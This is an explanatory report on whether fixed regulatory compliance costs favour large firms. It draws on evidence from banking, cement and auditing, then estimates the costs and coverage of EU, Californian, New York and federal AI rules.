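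Lawmakers can avoid a large jump in costs at a threshold by phasing in duties. Raising the threshold shifts the jump to larger firms, which can spread a fixed cost over more sales, but it also leaves more firms unregulated.

### Applying these results to one new law

Evidence from many industries is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one law. It shows that regulation can shift employment towards large firms even when total employment barely changes. Singla suggests that this is why earlier studies disagreed. Bailey and Thomas (2017) found that employment fell in more heavily regulated industries, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) found no effect.

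The averages are much less useful for predicting a particular law's effects. The inverted U reflects thousands of rules, many of which exempt small firms. A law without exemptions could burden the smallest firms most, and a law could also apply only to the largest. Differences between industries explain 36 per cent of the variation in compliance shares between workplaces, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

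Singla's estimates are also for a doubling of all the regulatory costs an industry has accumulated since 1977. A single law will usually add much less. If it added a tenth to that total, the estimates imply that the employment gap between the largest and smallest workplaces would widen by less than 1 per cent. But in an industry with few earlier rules, one law could multiply the total several times, and a pattern found in heavily regulated industries such as manufacturing may not hold there.

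Both American studies mainly measure size by number of employees, which is a poor measure for AI developers. A company with a few hundred employees may spend billions of dollars on computing. Its compliance work could be a large share of its wage bill and still a tiny share of its total costs.

Trebbi and colleagues examine a few individual laws. After Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, for example, card issuers' compliance share rose sharply while that of other non-bank lenders stayed flat. These comparisons show that one law can increase compliance work across an industry, but they use only industry averages, so they do not show whether small card issuers bore more of the cost than large ones.

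## Evidence from banking, auditing and cement

Studies of single industries come closer to showing the effect of one law. Banking, cement and auditing each came under a major new American law between 1990 and 2010, and researchers have studied what happened to small firms or newcomers in each.

### The decline of small banks

Critics often claim that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, put small banks out of business. The R Street Institute argues that community banks, which are small and lend mostly in their own area, faced the same regulatory framework as the largest banks but lacked the scale to absorb its costs. As evidence, it cites a fall in their number from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019.

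The numbers are correct. They come from the FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2020), a study by the agency that insures American bank deposits. But the number of banks has been falling since 1986. The FDIC compares the causes before and after 2011, as average yearly changes in the number of banks of all sizes:

| Cause | 1985–2011 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers between unaffiliated banks | −2.3% | −3.3% |
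| Mergers within one holding company | −1.5% | −0.6% |
| Failures | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| Other closures | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| New banks | +1.4% | +0.1% |
| Net change (rounded) | −3.2% | −4.3% |

Mergers of both kinds together removed 3.9 per cent of banks a year in each period. The decline sped up because almost nobody opened a new bank. But if new banks had kept opening at the old rate, the total would still have fallen by about 22 per cent instead of 30 in those eight years. Most of the decline therefore came from a wave of mergers that was already decades old.

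More than 36 per cent of larger banks also disappeared between 2012 and 2019, compared with just under 30 per cent of community banks. Other community banks bought about two thirds of the community banks that disappeared, but these were mostly the smaller ones, and more than half of the branches that changed hands went to larger banks.

The critics are right that more small banks chose to leave. The FDIC's *Regulatory Change and Community Banks* (2020) reports that between 2014 and 2019, just over 4 per cent of community banks a year sold themselves to an unaffiliated bank or liquidated. The previous record was 3.7 per cent, in 1997. Exit rates were especially high among the youngest and smallest banks.

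But small banks did not face the same rules as the largest. Dodd-Frank required only banks with more than 10 billion dollars in assets to run their own stress tests, and its limit on card fees applied only to banks above the same threshold. The law also shifted part of the cost of deposit insurance to large banks. Premiums for banks with less than 10 billion dollars in assets fell by a third in the quarter when that change took effect. Small banks still had to keep track of many rules and programmes. The FDIC counts 157 that applied to them between 2008 and 2019, an average of one every 28 days, though many of these helped banks.

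### Why so few new banks opened

An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year in the United States from 1976 to 2009. Only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015.

*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) estimated how much of this collapse would have happened without new regulation, using data on every American county from 1976 to 2013. In its model, founders open a bank in a county if they expect a profit there. The expected profit depends on the county's population and income, the federal funds rate (the main short-term US interest rate) and which major banking laws have taken effect.

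For 2006, the last year before the crisis, the model predicts 143 new banks, close to the actual 145. It predicts 35 with the economy and interest rates of 2013 but no new regulation, so 76 per cent of the fall would have happened anyway. A version with more variables, starting in 1999, puts that share at 75 per cent.

A founder put off by low interest rates might also have been put off by regulation, so the two effects overlap and the model does not imply that regulation caused the other quarter. Adams and Gramlich also ran the calculation the other way round, keeping the healthy economy of 2006 and adding only the change that the model estimates from 2010 onwards. The prediction fell from 143 to 7, or by 95 per cent. The weak economy left about 24 per cent of potential founders willing to enter, and the change after 2010 left about 5 per cent. Multiplying the two leaves roughly 1 per cent,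 or two banks a year.

The change after 2010 could have causes other than regulation, such as a greater fear of risk after the crisis, because it includes the effects of everything that shifted at about the same time and that the other variables miss. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to more than 90 per cent of the fall.

They favour the economic explanation for two further reasons. First, a new bank has no older loans still earning higher rates, so its profits depend heavily on current interest rates. The correlation between the federal funds rate and the interest margin (interest earned minus interest paid, relative to assets) is 0.92 for new banks and 0.27 for large established ones. Second, established banks also cut back sharply on expanding into new areas. Rules that applied only to new banks, such as a 2009 extension of their probation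 from three years to seven, cannot easily explain that.

McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, were less convinced. They pointed out that the model, read literally, predicts almost no new banks even after a full economic recovery. Banks' net interest income was also about as high as after the 2001 recession, when many more new banks opened.

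Later events supported this objection. The economy grew by an average of 2.3 per cent a year over the following decade, and the federal funds rate rose above 5 per cent in 2023, yet only nine new banks opened that year. Low interest rates may explain the initial fall in new banks, but not why so few opened after rates rose.

In a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) attribute the continued shortage of new banks mainly to technology. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without a branch, so fewer places need a new bank. Large banks can also spread the fixed cost of software over more customers, so that cost can deter newcomers as compliance costs can.

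The study relates the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 to eight factors. With a tax break for small banks in force and the other seven factors at their historical averages, the model predicts 182 new banks a year. Raising investment in information technology by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies) lowers that prediction by 88. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, where the US government publishes its rules, lowers it by 34.

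With 2023 values, the model predicts only 16 new banks. Lowering both the page count and the starting capital of new banks by one standard deviation would add 13 according to the article's main results, but five or six according to its conclusion. Both figures are small compared with the average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006.

The division between technology and regulation is less certain than these figures suggest. Investment in information technology grew over most of the period, so its estimated effect may include the effects of anything else that built up steadily, such as regulation. The *Federal Register* covers rules for the whole economy, not only for banks. Starting capital is also an ambiguous measure. FDIC figures show that the average for new small banks rose from $11.8 million in 2000–2010 to $29.6 million from 2015, far more than changes in capital rules can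 explain. Founders seem to have decided that a bank had to be bigger to succeed, and compliance costs may have been one of their reasons.

### What compliance costs a small bank

The evidence on banks' compliance costs comes from surveys and total overheads. Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann (2014), cited by McCord and colleagues, surveyed community banks and found that the median number of compliance staff rose from one to two in the three years after Dodd-Frank. More than 80 per cent of the banks estimated that their compliance costs had risen by over 5 per cent.

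An extra hire lowers profitability much more at a very small bank than at a large one. Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt (2013) estimated that hiring half a person would lower the profitability of the median bank with less than 50 million dollars in assets by 14 basis points, or 0.14 per cent of assets. If the half-post costs 35,000 dollars, it would have that effect on a bank with 25 million dollars in assets, while the same expense would be 0.00035 per cent of assets for a bank with 10 billion.

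Small banks are at a similar disadvantage in overheads. Between 1996 and 2019, community banks with less than 100 million dollars in assets spent 48 basis points more of their assets on overheads than those with over 500 million. For a bank with 50 million dollars in assets, the difference is 240,000 dollars a year. But the gap existed long before Dodd-Frank, and overheads across all community banks fell slightly relative to assets after 2008. Savings elsewhere may have hidden a rise in compliance costs, or banks may have avoided the costs by dropping a product.

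Mortgage lending offers some evidence that small banks dropped products. Lenders had to learn new mortgage rules after the financial crisis, which is a fixed cost. Between 2013 and 2019, about 11 per cent of community banks reduced their mortgage holdings by at least 5 per cent a year. Among those that had held less than 1 million dollars in mortgages, more than half did. The FDIC found that more small lenders pulled back in these years than in any of three earlier six-year periods, which included the financial crisis. It could not tell how much of the pullback was due to the rules and how much to competition from online lenders.

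### Cement plants that nobody built

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studies how the 1990 Amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American producers of Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. The law required every plant to obtain an operating permit and new plants to pass an additional environmental certification. Industry sources put the cost of each at $5 million to $10 million. The government took 12 years to issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants, so the cost of producing a ton of cement did not change. During the period Ryan studied, the law therefore imposed almost entirely fixed costs.

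Cement is also expensive to transport relative to its price, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. The median regional market has four firms, and losing one noticeably reduces competition.

Companies rarely disclose what it costs them to enter a market, so Ryan inferred it from their behaviour between 1980 and 1999. He first estimated demand, production costs and how firms' decisions to enter, expand or leave depended on the market's existing capacity. He then simulated the future many times to find the profit a newcomer could expect. A firm should enter only if that profit exceeds its sunk cost of entry, which it can never recover. If firms stay out of markets that look profitable, their entry costs must be high.

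Ryan assumed that entry costs vary between firms according to a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If *V* is the expected value of entering, then:

probability of entry = *Φ*((*V* − *μ*)/*σ*)

*Φ* gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Ryan chose the *μ* and *σ* that best matched how often firms entered under different conditions, separately for the years before and after the law.

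There were 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards. The estimated mean entry cost rose by 22 per cent, from 183 to 223 million dollars. Firms with unusually low costs are the most likely to enter, and the probability that a firm could enter for less than 50 million dollars fell from 9.6 to 3.8 per cent.

To estimate the harm, Ryan simulated a typical market with two established firms and two potential entrants. With the higher entry costs, the market had four firms 39 per cent of the time instead of 66 per cent, and the average price rose from $66.82 to $68.36 a ton. Consumers lost about $63 million over the simulated period, while the larger established firm gained $33 million. The net loss for everyone in the market was $30 million. Multiplying that by 27 regional markets gives about $810 million.

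Ryan also reports an upper figure of 3.2 billion dollars, which assumes that the whole industry had to start again from nothing. He gives it little weight as a national estimate. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air, which could outweigh the loss.

An ordinary cost-benefit study would have missed most of this, since such studies usually add up only what existing plants must spend on equipment and paperwork. The Environmental Protection Agency expected certification to cost no more than $5 million per plant. Ryan calculates that counting only such spending understates the total loss by at least $300 million, because it leaves out the plants firms never built and the higher prices customers then paid.

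It would also have been wrong about who gained. An established firm that spent 10 million dollars on its permit would appear to be 10 million worse off. In the simulation, weaker competition is worth 33 million to the larger firm, for a net gain of 23 million. Hviid and Olczak's model allows for this kind of gain. When Ryan simulated a market with no established firms, profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher cost of entry.

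The study's main weakness is that it compares the periods before and after 1990 without an unregulated group of plants. It also relies on only 19 entries. The estimated rise in entry costs, about 41 million dollars, is at least twice the industry's estimate of the combined cost of the permit and certification. Delays and legal risk could account for the rest, but so could another change that made building a plant less attractive after 1990, such as the growth in cement imports, which nearly doubled by 1998. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a standard error of 486 million dollars on the estimated loss of 810 million.

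### Small auditors after Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 such clients then left this market, according to *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011). The firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed, judging by inspection reports and reviews from other accountants. They were also more likely to have avoided those reviews or broken PCAOB rules. Their clients became more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive after moving to new auditors. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved auditing by giving weak firms a reason to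 leave.

Some of this evidence can be read differently, because a small firm that has already decided to give up its listed clients has little reason to comply with the PCAOB's rules. Its violations may reflect that decision as much as poor work. Fargher, Jiang and Yu re-examined the departures in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors* and did not find that the firms that left had done poorer audits. It is therefore uncertain whether the law drove out bad auditors in particular or just small ones.

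Inspections do seem to distinguish among small audit firms. Brian Daugherty, an accounting researcher at the University of Wisconsin, told Compliance Week that a bad report hurts the smallest firms most, often those with a single listed client. The client usually moves to another small auditor that has not had a bad report published. In such cases the first firm stops auditing listed companies, and the largest firms gain nothing. Small companies could generally still find an auditor, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Challenges for Small Companies*, a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

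The PCAOB's *Statement on the QC 1000 Adoption* contains an objection to a newer rule that requires even firms that issue no audit reports for listed companies to design a system of quality control. The cost of designing this system is therefore fixed in the strictest sense. In another statement, from 2025, a dissenter at the PCAOB warned that the pace of new standards would speed up the departure of small firms.

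### Four firms and the limits of punishment

The market for auditing large companies was already concentrated when Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Mergers had reduced the eight largest firms to five by 1998. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five, with obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron. Clients deserted the firm, a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

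That left Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped rich clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors charged several of its former partners but did not seek to convict the firm. KPMG agreed to pay 456 million dollars and accept an outside monitor, and the government agreed to drop the charge against the firm if it kept to the terms. Alberto Gonzales, then attorney general, said the agreement would protect innocent workers and others from the consequences of a conviction.

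Closing KPMG would also have left many large companies with little or no choice of auditor. A multinational needs an independent auditor with staff in many countries, and Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from selling certain consulting services to a company it audits. A company that loses its auditor and already buys such services from two of the other three large firms has one realistic choice left. Small auditors could not replace the lost firm. The GAO's 2008 report *Audits of Public Companies* found that large companies saw their choices as limited and that growth among smaller audit firms was unlikely to ease the concentration. It found no clear effect of concentration on fees.

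If authorities will not risk destroying a firm, the largest fine it can expect is one it can survive. Suppose that a scheme earns an audit firm 300 million dollars and has a 25 per cent chance of discovery. A fine must exceed 1.2 billion to make the scheme unprofitable. If the firm could survive a fine of only 800 million and knows that the authorities will go no higher, its expected penalty is 200 million and the scheme is still profitable. A very large auditor may therefore break the law because the authorities will not risk the harm its collapse would do to its customers, whereas the startup in the Indian example did so because it had too little to lose.

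Prosecutors probably had other reasons to be lenient towards KPMG besides the small number of large audit firms. Thousands of employees lost their jobs when Andersen collapsed, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, and prosecutors would have had reason to avoid a repeat even in a market with 20 large auditors. But losing one firm of 20 would have harmed clients much less. Supervisors of a few large AI developers could face the same difficulty if a severe penalty threatened to close one of them.

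### Where fixed costs mattered most

The evidence that fixed compliance costs were the main cause of concentration is strongest for cement. The law required an extra certification only for new plants and did not change production costs, and customers could not easily buy from distant plants. Established firms had already built their plants, so the higher cost of entry protected them.

New banks also had to meet requirements that established banks had not faced, such as the longer probation. But those requirements came at the same time as a recession and near-zero interest rates, while online banking was making branches less important. Fixed costs probably discouraged some founders, and the retreat of the smallest mortgage lenders is consistent with this. The evidence does not show that compliance costs were the main cause, and the merger wave was well under way before Dodd-Frank.

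In auditing, Sarbanes-Oxley very likely drove out many small firms, but nobody has separated the effect of compliance costs from the effect of inspectors exposing poor work. The dominance of the four largest firms came from earlier mergers and the prosecution of Andersen, not from Sarbanes-Oxley. A multinational looking for an auditor would have had the same four to choose from even if all 600 small auditors had stayed.

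The effect of a fixed cost thus depended heavily on whether newcomers paid more than established firms and whether the firms it deterred would have competed with the largest. An AI law that required costly certification for new models but exempted those already on sale would resemble the cement case. A law that drove out small developers of specialised software would be closer to the auditing case, unless their customers moved to the largest companies.

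## What AI laws require, of whom, and at what cost

AI laws assign duties according to a model's power, its developer's revenue and what the model is used for. The most demanding duties, such as testing for catastrophic risks, apply only to companies that train very large models. But rules on sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, can apply to a firm with three employees.

### High-risk uses in the EU

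The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results used there. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended for uses such as selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness or helping the police. AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, is also high-risk.

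Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to CMS's *High-risk AI systems*, a law firm's guide, this company must manage risks throughout each system's life, use good-quality data and write technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* also lists a quality management system (written procedures for the company's work on such products), logs, registration and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. In many cases the company can carry out this assessment itself. Firms that only use the system have lighter duties, such as having trained staff oversee it.

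A small firm can take on the full set of duties without training a model by putting its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifying the system, or using it for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, a startup that builds a CV-ranking tool on a rented chatbot model would be responsible for a high-risk system.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed those for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the law's preamble, EU lawmakers concede that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made the burden "heavier than expected".

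The Omnibus also offers relief to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, and to a new category called small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines a small mid-cap as a company that is larger than an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and either yearly revenue of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million euros. Both groups may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and they get priority access to the EU's new "sandbox", where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

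Only SMEs may simplify parts of the quality management system, and before the Omnibus only firms with fewer than ten employees could. An SME loses this option if it has "partner" or "linked" enterprises, which usually means another company owns at least a quarter of it, although the EU's definition makes exceptions for venture capital funds. A startup partly owned by a large technology company might therefore have to build the full system.

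The change in fines may matter more to growing companies. INNOQ's *Article 99* gives the maximum for breaking most high-risk duties as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. Under the original law, a company's maximum fine jumped from 1.5 million to 15 million euros when it outgrew the SME category at a revenue of 50 million. Small mid-caps now also face the lower figure, so the jump comes at a revenue of about 150 million, from 4.5 million to 15 million. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that growing companies previously lost support as soon as they exceeded the SME limits.

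*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". This is partly true, because delaying a cost does not reduce it, and even small firms must still provide the same level of protection. The simplified quality management system could save them a lot, but the Commission still has to write guidelines on what they may leave out.

One provision favours established companies of every size. A high-risk system already on sale when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model can keep selling more. A newcomer in 2028 must complete all the compliance work before its first sale. This resembles the American cement rules, which required an extra certification only for new plants. But cement plants last for decades,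 while software companies revise their products often, so most established systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025 the AI Act has also imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models. According to guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document how it built the model, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of genuinely free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

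The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to open-source models. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

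Reaching the threshold of 10²³ calculations costs roughly 140,000 dollars in computing, and reaching 10²⁵ costs about 14 million. These estimates assume that developers rent Nvidia H100 chips for 2 dollars an hour and achieve 40 per cent of each chip's maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A startup can afford to reach the lower threshold, but most can't afford to reach the higher one.

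Fine-tuning rarely makes a firm responsible for someone else's model, because the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm can't determine or estimate that compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. At the same prices, reaching these limits would cost about $4.6 million and $46,000. Even a firm that exceeds the limit generally has to document only its own changes under the Commission's guidelines. The AI Act therefore does little to push firms from fine-tuning models back to renting them, except where the resulting product has a high-risk use.

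The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026. The maximum is again 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but small companies are not limited to the lower figure, as they are for high-risk products. A startup with revenue of 2 million euros could in theory be fined 15 million euros over its own model, but at most 60,000 euros over a high-risk product built on another company's model.

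### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold. Both cover developers that have trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which would cost about 140 million dollars at the same prices. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue also exceeds 500 million dollars. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

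New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version defined large developers by computing instead of revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that this version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's maximum is 1 million per violation. New York's financial regulator can still write further rules, so the two states' requirements may diverge.

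These penalties are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic reported revenue of 17 billion dollars for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about a million dollars every eight minutes. At that pace, the EU's penalty of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about 2 billion dollars.

| Rules | Who bears the main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Companies of any size that develop or rebrand a system for a listed use | €15 million or 3% of revenue (the lower of the two for SMEs and small mid-caps, otherwise the higher) |
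| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models above about 10²³ calculations, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as licensing in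 practice. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which AI executives call this approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration proposed.

If the government's review holds up a release, the delay is likely to be the main cost of the federal framework. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent. At the company's third-quarter pace, a 30-day delay would cost it about $550 million in sales. A developer with a hundredth of the revenue would lose a hundredth as much, so this cost is variable and does not favour large firms. A small developer with one product might still suffer more, since it would have to pay its staff for a month with little income.

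State and city rules on particular uses are more likely to affect small firms. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, with no exemption for small employers. Illinois has a law on AI in employment that can apply to a company with a single employee. A startup that sells hiring software across the country has to study each law, even where the technical work is the same. New York City lets several employers rely on one audit, so a software company can arrange it once for all its customers. That spreads the cost, but it also favors software companies that already have many customers.

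### Which costs are fixed

Many of the duties impose fixed costs, but some cost a company money once, and others do so for every product or every place where it operates:

| What the cost grows with | Examples |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Quality management system, safety framework, copyright policy, EU representative |
| Number of systems or models | Risk management, technical documentation, conformity assessment, registration, model tests, summary of training data |
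| Number of jurisdictions | Legal advice, separate filings and disclosures |
| Use or sales | Human oversight, storing logs, investigating incidents |

A compliance cost per system does not always favour large companies. If compliance costs 30,000 euros per system, a startup with one system and sales of 2 million euros spends 1.5 per cent of its revenue on it. A company with 50 systems and sales of 100 million euros spends the same percentage, or somewhat less if it can reuse documents and tests.

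A few duties do not fit into a single row. A company must protect a powerful model against theft however many customers it has, but a more valuable model attracts more skilled thieves and so needs stronger protection. Tests for dangerous capabilities become more elaborate as models improve, even if sales stay the same. For frontier developers, these costs probably grow more with the capability of the models they are trying to build than with the size of the business.

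### The source of the 17 per cent and the 400,000 euros

In debates about the AI Act, people often claim that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system and that it costs a small firm up to 400,000 euros. Both figures derive from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared for the European Commission.

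The study assumes that a high-risk system costs 170,000 euros to develop and that the company making it does not yet meet any of the law's requirements. It estimates the cost of five requirements: 2,763 euros for checking training data, 4,390 for records, 3,627 for information to users, 7,764 for human oversight and 10,733 for accuracy and robustness. The total is 29,277 euros, or 17.2 per cent of the development cost.

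Later in 2021, Laurer, Renda and Yeung pointed out in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that a company that already tests its products and keeps records would spend less, and that one whose system is not high-risk would have none of these costs. They were responding partly to critics who had applied the 17 per cent figure to all AI spending. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk. If such systems account for 10 per cent of AI spending, the average overhead across all AI is at most 1.7 per cent.

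People still cite the figure without these conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites Laurer and colleagues for the claim that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total expense. Even in the study's worst case, compliance adds 17 per cent to the development cost, so it is about 15 per cent of the total. Some accounts, including Song (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree, also present the 29,277 euros as a yearly cost. If that were right, five years of compliance would cost almost as much as developing the system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system, which would be 14 to 24 per cent of the same 170,000 euros.

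In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, warned that an SME with revenue of 10 million euros could pay up to 400,000 euros to deploy a high-risk system. On a profit margin of 10 per cent, that is 40 per cent of a year's profit. Most of the 400,000 euros is for a quality management system. The Center used an estimate by Renda and colleagues that such a system costs 193,000 to 330,050 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance comes to 401,450 euros.

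This figure, too, has been quoted without its conditions. It applies to a company with no quality management system, whereas makers of medical devices, for example, already need one under other laws. It is also a cost per company, but *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* gives it as the cost for some types of AI system, which suggests that a firm with three systems would pay 1.2 million euros. The second and third systems would add much less because they could use the same procedures.

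The 2021 estimates could also be too low. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI startups by the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, 33 per cent expected their products to count as high-risk, at least twice the Commission's estimate. Building on a foundation model can make development much cheaper. If a downstream firm develops its product for 50,000 euros and compliance still costs 29,277 euros, the overhead is 59 per cent instead of 17 per cent. The study does not estimate the cost of the duties on foundation models, because the Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain them.

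### PerceptIn's account of its own costs

The best-known figures from a startup come from Wu and Liu, who reported that compliance cost PerceptIn an average of 344,000 dollars per deployment. Shaoshan Liu founded the company, and the version of their analysis in the Kennedy School Review, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, draws on what they call "first-hand experience". The Review is a Harvard Kennedy School student journal, which may explain why an opinion piece in Fortune credited the finding to the school's researchers.

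The article describes three PerceptIn projects. In China, the company spent $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, on tests that simulated traffic situations. A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios, which took 400 person-days instead of the expected 20 and cost $200,000. In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over more than two years on promotion, marketing and preparation before it could discuss permits with the transport ministry.

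These three costs average 333,000 dollars, close to the article's average of 344,000, although the article does not list the projects behind that figure. Half of the total comes from Japan, where Wu and Liu count marketing as compliance because its purpose was to win officials' trust. A stricter definition would exclude at least some of that marketing. Some of the Chinese testing might have been necessary even without a regulator, since a company that puts driverless vehicles on the road needs to know how they behave.

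Wu and Liu found that compliance cost 2.3 times as much as research and development, and they contrast this with the estimate for the AI Act, which they give as 17.6 per cent. The comparison is not a fair test of that estimate, because PerceptIn's projects took place before the AI Act existed and the company needed permission to operate vehicles in public places, which most software does not need. PerceptIn's experience is better evidence that unclear rules are expensive for a small company. Its European project went so far over budget because nobody could say in advance what the city would ask for.

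### Costs compared with the size of the firm

Suppose that a frontier developer meets its legal duties by employing 50 people, at 500,000 dollars a year each, to write its safety framework, test its models and report incidents. They would cost 25 million dollars a year, which is about 4 per cent of the estimated 630 million dollars that Google spent on training Gemini, and 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of 68 billion dollars. The extra cost of SB 53 would be lower, because the leading developers had published safety frameworks before the law required them.

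The table compares this with the AI Act estimates from 2021. It treats a euro as worth a dollar, which does not affect the picture:

| Cost | Startup with a seed round of 3 million | Firm with revenue of 10 million | Developer with revenue of 68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five requirements for one high-risk system (29,277) | 1.0% | 0.3% | Under 0.0001% |
| Quality management system, first year (up to 401,450) | 13.4% | 4.0% | Under 0.001% |
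| Frontier safety team of 50 (25 million a year) | Not required | Not required | 0.04% |

The frontier duties cost far more, but the companies that bear them can easily afford them. A quality management system could use up an eighth of the money a startup has raised to build its first product, or more than two months of work for a startup with 18 months of funding. The startup's cost should be lower if the Commission's simplified version of the system turns out to be useful.

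Large companies can also face large compliance costs. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the biggest online platforms. ITIF is an American think tank that opposes the law. At 250 dollars an hour, the work would have cost about 150 million dollars, which would ruin a startup but equals only 0.09 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

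The effect on competition therefore depends on which part of the AI industry a law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are unlikely to reduce the number of frontier developers, because complying costs little compared with training a frontier model, and they do not apply to most other firms. The high-risk rules and the various state laws could discourage small downstream firms. Google and OpenAI would not necessarily gain from that, because many of those firms are their customers.

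### Cheaper computing and outdated thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing becomes cheaper, so a rule that lawmakers wrote for a few very large companies could eventually cover ordinary startups. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost of training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would fall from $14 million to $3.5 million in four years. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025.

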